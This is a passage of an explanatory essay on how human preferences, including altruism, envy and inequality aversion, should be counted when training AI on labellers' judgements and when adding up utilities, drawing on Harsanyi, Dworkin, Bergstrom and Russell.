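Even then, the method is only approximately strategyproof. A labeller may still gain a little by misreporting, but the upper bound on her gain shrinks as she makes more comparisons. The system also gets closer to the best achievable average welfare as the number of labellers grows, if each makes enough comparisons. One part of the bound on the remaining error is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of labellers and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. If a developer doubles the number of labellers, each has to make four times as many comparisons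 to keep that part from growing.

Other researchers have proposed paying labellers in ways that reward honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider this often impractical.

In this theory, a labeller's true reward function describes what she wants the trained system to do. A responder who rejects $3 because she wants AI systems to make fair offers may therefore be reporting honestly, even though she would accept $3 in an ordinary game. If the experimenters had asked what she would normally accept, rejecting $3 would be a misreport.

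### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels reflect no preference, not even one that the labeller is misreporting. In two datasets of human ratings, they looked for cases where the same person had rated the same or very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases in one dataset and 36% in the other. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

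They then examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical text differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to people having no real opinion and 14 to people making up a judgement on the spot. For example, someone gave 87 and later 54 to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Since the researchers chose these 44 cases for their inconsistency, we can't use the figures to estimate how common such ratings are overall. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many labels, especially those where one answer is clearly better, probably reflect stable preferences.

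Inconsistency didn't average out in the dataset about harmful prompts, because the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. This is why removing the most inconsistent people changed so many of the majority's verdicts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so the top of the scale may create part of the link between consistency and high ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

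They expect genuine preferences to stay the same over time and when the wording changes. The people who trained an AI in the ultimatum game had preferences of some kind, since they accepted far more high offers than low ones. In the 2024 experiments, their new behaviour also lasted into a second session. It depended on whether the experimenters had mentioned AI training, but this is more than a change in wording if people care what the AI will do to others.

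### Learning to dislike inequality

People can also learn to dislike inequality from someone else. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a three-stage ultimatum game. In the first of two experiments, 200 people began by responding for themselves to offers of between 10 and 90 cents out of a dollar. They then responded on behalf of another player, the Teacher, with none of their own money at stake, and found out after each decision what the Teacher would have preferred. Finally, they responded for themselves again.

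For half the participants, the Teacher usually rejected offers of 10 and 30 cents. For the other half, the Teacher also tended to reject offers of 70 and 90 cents, which would have put the Teacher ahead.

Both groups later rejected more low offers than they had at the start. Only people whose Teacher disliked being ahead also rejected more high offers. This group rated those offers less fair than before, by about half a point for 70 cents and three quarters of a point for 90 cents, on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Neither group became more likely to reject equal splits, so they hadn't simply got used to rejecting offers.

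Zhang and colleagues compared several models of how people learned from the Teacher. In the best one, people worked out the Teacher's α and β from the feedback, rather than just learning which offers to reject. That doesn't prove they adopted those values as their own, because they may have thought the experimenters wanted them to behave like the Teacher.

A paid labeller may judge answers on behalf of strangers while a research team tells her when it disagrees. She may learn to predict the team's judgements, or she may gradually come to share them. If she comes to share them, asking her to be honest would not recover the preferences she had when she started.

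## Should concern for others count when people's utilities are added up?

Suppose a labeller wants a chatbot to treat strangers fairly. A government or an AI developer that tries to serve everyone's preferences has to decide whether to count her wish in addition to what the strangers want for themselves. The simplest way to combine preferences is the utilitarian method of adding up everyone's utility and choosing the option with the largest total. This requires a common unit of utility, which choices alone don't supply. Even with a common unit, the total depends on whether we add up own-payoff utilities or choice utilities.

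### How Ben's feelings decide who gets the drug

Write u_i for person i's own-payoff utility, and a_ij for the weight that person i puts on person j's. Person i's choice utility is then

U_i = u_i + Σ a_ij·u_j

where the sum runs over everyone except i. If we add up these utilities, each person's own-payoff utility appears once on her own account and again for everyone who cares about her. Person j's own-payoff utility therefore gets a total weight of

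1 + Σ a_ij

where the sum now runs over everyone except j. The weight is above 1 for someone whom others like and below 1 for someone whom they envy.

Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug, which is worth 10 to Ann or 12 to Cy. If only their own payoffs count, the doctor should treat Cy. But suppose Ben, who is healthy, cares about Ann with a weight of 0.5. If his concern counts too, treating Ann adds 10 for her and 5 for Ben, a total of 15, so she gets the dose. Or suppose Ben has no feelings about Ann but envies Cy, with a weight of −0.25. Treating Cy then adds 12 for Cy and subtracts 3 for Ben, a total of 9, which is less than Ann's 10, so Ann again gets the dose. In both cases, Ben's feelings change who gets the drug, even though the choice doesn't affect his own health.

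If five people envied Cy as much as Ben does, Cy's weight would be −0.25, and the doctor would get a higher total by pouring the drug away than by giving it to Cy.

This problem arises only when concern for others is uneven, which favours people with many friends and penalises people with many enemies. If 11 people each put a weight of 0.1 on each of the others, for example, everybody's total weight is 2, and the doctor ranks the patients as if nobody cared about anyone else.

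### Caring about someone's whole utility

Ben may care about Ann's whole utility, including her feelings about other people, and not only about her own payoff. In that case

U_i = u_i + Σ a_ij·U_j

If we collect the weights in a matrix A, with zeros on its diagonal, this becomes U = u + AU, and the solution is

U = (I − A)⁻¹u

where I is the identity matrix. When the weights are small enough, (I − A)⁻¹ equals I + A + A² + A³ and so on. The first term is each person's own payoff. The second is their concern for other people's payoffs, the third is their concern for those people's concerns, and the later terms continue the chain.

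If Ann and Ben care about each other with a weight of 0.5, Ann's utility is (u_A + 0.5u_B)/0.75. Giving her the drug raises her utility by 13.3 and Ben's by 6.7, for a total of 20, compared with 15 in the simpler version. If they instead envy each other with a weight of −0.5, treating Ann adds 6.7 to the total, compared with 5 in the simpler version, because the fall in Ben's utility raises Ann's.

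The solution makes sense only if these echoes die away. They always do if each person's weights on others, ignoring minus signs, add up to less than 1. For two people who care about each other with weights a and b, the product ab has to be below 1. If both weights are exactly 1, the equations usually have no solution. If both are 2, the solution is absurd. Ann's utility is then −(u_A + 2u_B)/3, so a gift to either person makes both worse off, even though each likes the money and wishes the other well.

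We can't tell from Ann's choices which version describes her. Her utility if she cares about Ben's whole utility is 4/3 times her utility if she cares about his own payoff, so she makes the same choices in both versions, including choices between lotteries. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, notes that under reasonable conditions, economists can rewrite utilities that depend on other people's utilities as utilities that depend on other people's payoffs. But the doctor's total for treating Ann is 20 in the first version and 15 in the second, so if the drug were worth 17 to Cy, Ann would get it in the first version and Cy would get it in the second. The doctor could settle this by measuring everyone's utility in units of their own payoff, which gives 15, but no observation requires him to.

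### Inequality aversion in the total

Fehr and Schmidt's preferences also change the total. Take two people with a gap of g dollars between them. The gap costs the richer one β·g and the poorer one α·g, so their utilities add up to

total money − (β of the richer + α of the poorer)·g

With β = 0.25 and α = 0.5, each dollar of difference between two people's payoffs lowers the sum of their utilities by 0.75. If they divide $16 12–4, their utilities add up to 16 − 0.75·8 = 10, the same as if they divided $10 equally. An economist who adds up these utilities will give egalitarian advice without having decided that equality matters. If she also thinks that equality matters in itself and adds her own penalty for inequality, she counts inequality twice.

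If the poorer person's α and the richer person's β add up to more than 1, burning a dollar of the richer person's money raises total utility. The average α and β in Nunnari and Pozzi's review add up to only about 0.8, but the sum exceeds 1 if the poorer person has an α of 1 and the richer person minds being ahead at all.

People who strongly dislike being behind also get priority over equally poor people who have accepted having less. Suppose two equally poor people, one with an α of 0 and the other with an α of 1, each live next to a richer neighbour with a β of 0.25. An extra dollar adds 1.25 to the total if it goes to the first person and 2.25 if it goes to the second.

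### Why count everything?

Despite these results, there is a serious case for adding up choice utilities as they are. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi defends a principle he calls preference autonomy, which holds that what is good for a person ultimately depends on what that person wants. An analyst who excludes some of those wants replaces people's judgement of what matters with his own. Harsanyi does exclude some, but he acknowledges that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart took the opposite view.

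Filtering out concern for others can also lead to a choice that everyone opposes. Suppose two people have to choose between dividing $10 as 8–2 and taking $4.50 each, which wastes a dollar. If the person who would get $8 has a β of 0.7, the 8–2 division is worth 8 − 0.7·6 = 3.8 to her, so she prefers $4.50 each. So does the other person. An arbitrator who counted only the money each person receives would impose 8–2 against the wishes of both. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses such filtering as laundering preferences and relates it to the Pareto principle, the principle that an option everyone prefers is better.

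Someone who wants to count everything can also partly answer the complaint about double counting. Ben seems to get more than one vote because he has a weight of 1 for himself and 0.5 for Ann. We can scale his weights down to add up to 1, giving two thirds to himself and one third to Ann, so that any influence he has on Ann's behalf reduces the influence he has on his own. Treating Ann still counts for 13.3, against 12 for treating Cy, but it is harder to object that Ben has had more than his share. Cy can still object that his treatment depends on whether anyone healthy is fond of him.

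### Leaving out hostility

Harsanyi's first filter removes mistakes. He distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which appear in her behaviour, from her true preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and was calm, and he counts only the true ones. But a well-informed and calm person can still be spiteful, so he adds a second filter that excludes "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice".

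Harsanyi argues that utilitarians care about satisfying people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of ill will. He says a spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, except for the hostile part of his personality. Excluding hostile preferences protects Cy from Ben's envy, and it would stop the doctor from pouring the drug away.

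Stuart Russell, in *Provably Beneficial AI*, proposes something similar for machines that learn human preferences from behaviour. His slides list nastiness among the ways real people depart from simple models, and he recommends that the machine "zero out negative-altruism preferences (sadism, pride/envy)". In our formula, that means replacing every negative a_ij with 0. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is more tentative. Citing Harsanyi, it lists the preferences of evil individuals among the open problems of deciding for more than one person.

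Setting negative weights to zero is less simple with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences. In Dean's version of their formula, someone who has less than the other person has a utility of (1 + α)·own − α·other. If the machine deletes the whole penalty for the gap, an extra dollar for her counts as 1. If it deletes only the negative weight on the other person's money, an extra dollar for her counts as 1 + α, which keeps part of her envy by treating it as an especially strong desire for money. The machine can't learn from her behaviour which deletion is right.

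Filtering out hostility also leaves favouritism in place. Suppose a hundred healthy people each put a weight of 0.01 on Ann because she belongs to their ethnic group, and none on Cy, who doesn't. They wish Cy no harm, so the filter removes nothing. But their concern for Ann raises the total for her treatment to 20, and she gets the drug even though it would have done Cy more good.

### Leaving out every preference about what others get

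The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different line in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, he calls a preference personal if it is about what the person holding it does or gets, and external if it is about what other people do or get. He argues that people have a right to equal consideration when a society assigns goods and opportunities, and that respecting this right means counting only their personal preferences. In his view, counting external preferences too would count some people's interests twice.

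This rule handles the case of the hundred neighbours. It ignores Ben's affection for Ann and his envy of Cy for the same reason. Cy gets the drug because it would help him more. Patients don't have to be popular to be treated fairly, and the doctor doesn't have to decide whether a feeling is hostile.

Harsanyi later moved to this position. In a note to *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he says that we should exclude all external preferences from the social utility function, the total that a society should maximise. But when we judge how well off an individual is, he thinks it sensible to include, for example, her wishes for her family and close friends. A mother may thus be better off because her son has recovered, even though the doctor who chose between her son and another patient should have ignored her wishes.

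The line between personal and external preferences is not always clear. A man who refuses to share a ward with Cy because of Cy's ethnic group has a preference about where he himself will sleep, so it seems to count as personal. Chang lists personal preferences based on external ones as a separate problem. Ann's husband may also have personal reasons for wanting her treated, such as having company and someone to share the rent with. These benefits to him count under Dworkin's rule, so people with many dependants will still tend to get more weight than people who live alone.

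The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore concern for others only when it makes a person's preferences diverge from her own welfare. If Ben is happier when Ann recovers, his happiness counts like any other, but if he would vote to treat her and feel no different afterwards, his vote doesn't count. In Sen's terms, sympathy would matter and commitment would not. This removes the double counting, since Ben's happiness is part of his own welfare. But the same reasoning seems to count the misery that envy causes, so if treating Cy would upset Ben badly enough, the drug would go to Ann instead.

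### When altruism cancels out

Economists face the same question when they ask the public what a park or a safer road is worth. Bergstrom describes a survey that Viscusi, Magat and Forrest ran in Greensboro, North Carolina. On average, people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. If answers like these went into a cost–benefit analysis, most of the benefits would come from altruism.

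Bergstrom argues against counting concern for others when people's utilities are added up. Alice and Bob, for example, share a home and could rent a larger one for an extra $250 a month. The larger home has a study that only Alice would use and a lounge that only Bob would use. Each would pay $100 for their own room and another $50 for the other person to have theirs. The benefits seem to add up to $300, which is more than the extra rent.

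But suppose they split the rent. Alice pays $125 for a study worth $100 to her, so she is $25 worse off. Bob is $25 worse off too, and since Alice cares half as much about his money as about her own, that costs her another $12.50. Both regret the move. The mistake was to count the pleasure each takes in the other's room but not how much each minds the other's rent. If we include both, they gain from moving only when the extra rent is below $200, the sum of what each would pay for their own room.

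An analyst could get the right answer by asking each of them what they would pay for their own benefits from the larger home, ignoring the other's, but would get the wrong one by asking what the home was worth. Another economist, Johansson, suggested asking people what they would pay if everyone else were taxed exactly what the project was worth to them.

Bergstrom's general result applies to what he calls pure altruism, in which people care about others' well-being as those others see it. If private values add up to more than a project costs, there is some way to share the cost that leaves everyone better off, even by their altruistic preferences. But everyone could also gain from some projects that fail this test, because people may accept a private loss for the sake of someone they care about. Under some technical conditions, and if no gift of money would already please both giver and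 receiver, private values can still be used to decide whether to provide slightly more or slightly less of something. According to Bergstrom, Milgrom (1993) also held in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* that private values are the right measure. Hanemann replied that people's altruistic reasons for valuing something are as legitimate as any other.

The doctor's choice between Ann and Cy shows how much this argument depends on payments. Suppose we measure the drug's value in thousands of dollars. If the doctor treats Ann, she gains 10, Ben gains 5 and Cy gains nothing. If the doctor treats Cy and he pays Ann 11, she gains 11, Ben gains 5.5 and Cy gains 1. All three prefer the second outcome, so comparing private values identifies the right patient even though Ben's altruism counts in full. But if Cy has no money, or the hospital forbids such deals, treating him leaves Ann and Ben worse off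 than treating her would. Whether to ignore Ben's affection is then again a moral question, which Bergstrom's theorem doesn't resolve. Bergstrom recommends using cost–benefit analysis only as a first step, before asking who would actually win and lose.

The cancelling also fails when people are paternalistic and care about one part of another person's life regardless of that person's own priorities. Suppose Alice and Bob are buying safety equipment instead of space, with the same values, and each cares about the other's safety but not the other's money. If each pays $125, each gets $100 of safety and gains $50 from knowing the other is safe, which leaves both $25 better off. They would be willing to pay up to $300 in total. If each also cared a little about the other's expenses, the limit would be between $200 and $300. Bergstrom reports a result of this kind by Jones-Lee, who found that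 when concern for others is focused on safety, the right value lies between the private value and the full altruistic one.

Government agencies put a value on preventing a death by estimating what people will pay to reduce risks to themselves. *The Value of Human Life* argues that agencies should also count what people would pay to protect others, because the usual argument for ignoring altruism overlooks concern specifically for others' safety.

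But counting such concern can harm the person it is meant to protect. Suppose only Alice needs the equipment, and she would pay the full $125. It is worth $100 to her and $50 to Bob, so the total benefit exceeds the cost, but buying it would leave her $25 worse off. If Bob pays $30 of the cost, both of them gain. When paternalists can contribute like this, they don't need to make someone else pay the full cost.

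### The same filters on one rejected offer

These positions lead to different conclusions about the responder who turned down $2 out of $10. Suppose an arbitrator can either enforce the proposer's 8–2 split or give each player $4 and keep the other $2 as a fee. The proposer cares only about his own money.

If we give "nothing for either" a utility of 0, the split she rejected is worth 8 to the proposer and less than 0 to her, so it totals less than 8. The alternative of $4 each totals 8. An arbitrator who counts everything will therefore choose $4 each, whatever her reason for rejecting the offer. One who counts only money will enforce the rejected split, which totals $10.

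The filters in between depend on her motive. She may have envied the proposer's $8, or she may have been claiming fair treatment.

| What the arbitrator counts | If she was envious | If she was claiming fair treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | $4 each | $4 each |
| Everything except hostile motives | 8–2 | $4 each |
| Everything except the penalty for being behind | 8–2 | 8–2 |
| Personal preferences only | 8–2 | Depends on whether fair treatment is something she gets |
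| Effects on well-being only | $4 each, if envy hurts her enough | $4 each, if the insult hurts her enough |

*Bergstrom's rule isn't in the table because his theorems assume that nobody loses when someone else gains.*

The second row assumes that the arbitrator knows why she rejected the offer. But the rejection is the same in both columns, and envy and a response to unfair treatment are hard to tell apart even with further experiments. An AI system that inferred her preferences from her choices would be more likely to apply the third row. It would find a negative weight on the proposer's money and remove it, whether the weight came from envy or from a fair complaint.

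Harsanyi's wording doesn't settle her case either. His list of excluded motives includes resentment, and someone who has just received an insulting offer may well resent it. His argument is more helpful than his list. Goodwill towards her gives us no reason to help her hurt the proposer for its own sake, but it could give us a reason to help her get a decent share. Harsanyi admits that he has no precise criterion. He mentions the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who wanted to count only legitimate interests but did not say clearly which those were. Harsanyi thinks a satisfactory theory of them would be a major step forward.

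Dworkin's rule raises a different difficulty. The responder's complaint is external if she objects to the proposer having $8, but it seems personal if she objects to him treating her with contempt, because that happened to her. She may not be able to separate the two objections herself, because the proposer's $8 is her evidence of the contempt.

### Would a filter discard what people care about most?

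Many people care more about their children, their religion or ending some cruelty than about most of what they get for themselves. A rule that removes every preference about how others fare would leave these concerns out but still count minor preferences, such as a taste in furniture. Harsanyi himself stresses how much such concerns matter, writing that parents make sacrifices mainly for their children's happiness and that any pleasure they take in it is secondary.

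One reply is that the people someone cares about are already counted in the total. If a treatment helps a child, the child's benefit is included, and it shouldn't count for more because the child has two devoted parents instead of one. Parents can still spend their own money and time on their child if their concern is left out of the total, but they get no extra influence over what other people receive.

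This reply works less well when people care about someone or something that isn't in the total. Bergstrom discusses surveys that ask how much a household would pay to increase the number of whooping cranes, an endangered bird that most respondents will never see. If the total includes only human utilities, and we remove people's preferences about anything but their own situation, the cranes count for almost nothing. We could add the cranes' welfare to the total, but many people want the species to survive, which differs from wanting each bird to have a pleasant life.

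These surveys also show how hard it is to interpret people's answers. When researchers went back to the respondents of one wildlife survey and asked why they would pay, about 40% said they wanted to do their fair share. Others took pleasure in knowing that the animals would continue to exist, or in having contributed to a good cause. The amounts people say they would pay don't reveal these motives, so an analyst who wanted to count some and exclude others would need to ask about them. A developer whose reward model pools anonymous labels can't go back and ask the people who provided them.

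Another reply is that adding up commitments misunderstands them. Someone who thinks torture is wrong doesn't think so because it bothers her, and she would not accept that it becomes right once enough people enjoy it. Counting her view as a preference of a certain strength turns an argument about what should happen into a fact about her. It would be better to let her view influence, as an argument, which rules we adopt and whose interests we count. On this view, we respect her commitment by filtering it out of the sum.

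That requires some other way for people's moral views to have an effect, such as a public debate or a vote on the rules. Russell proposes a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. Moral views can affect what such a machine does only as preferences, except for the views of whoever designs the filter. If the designer removed every preference that wasn't about a person's own life, the machine would have no reason to protect whooping cranes unless someone hoped to see one.
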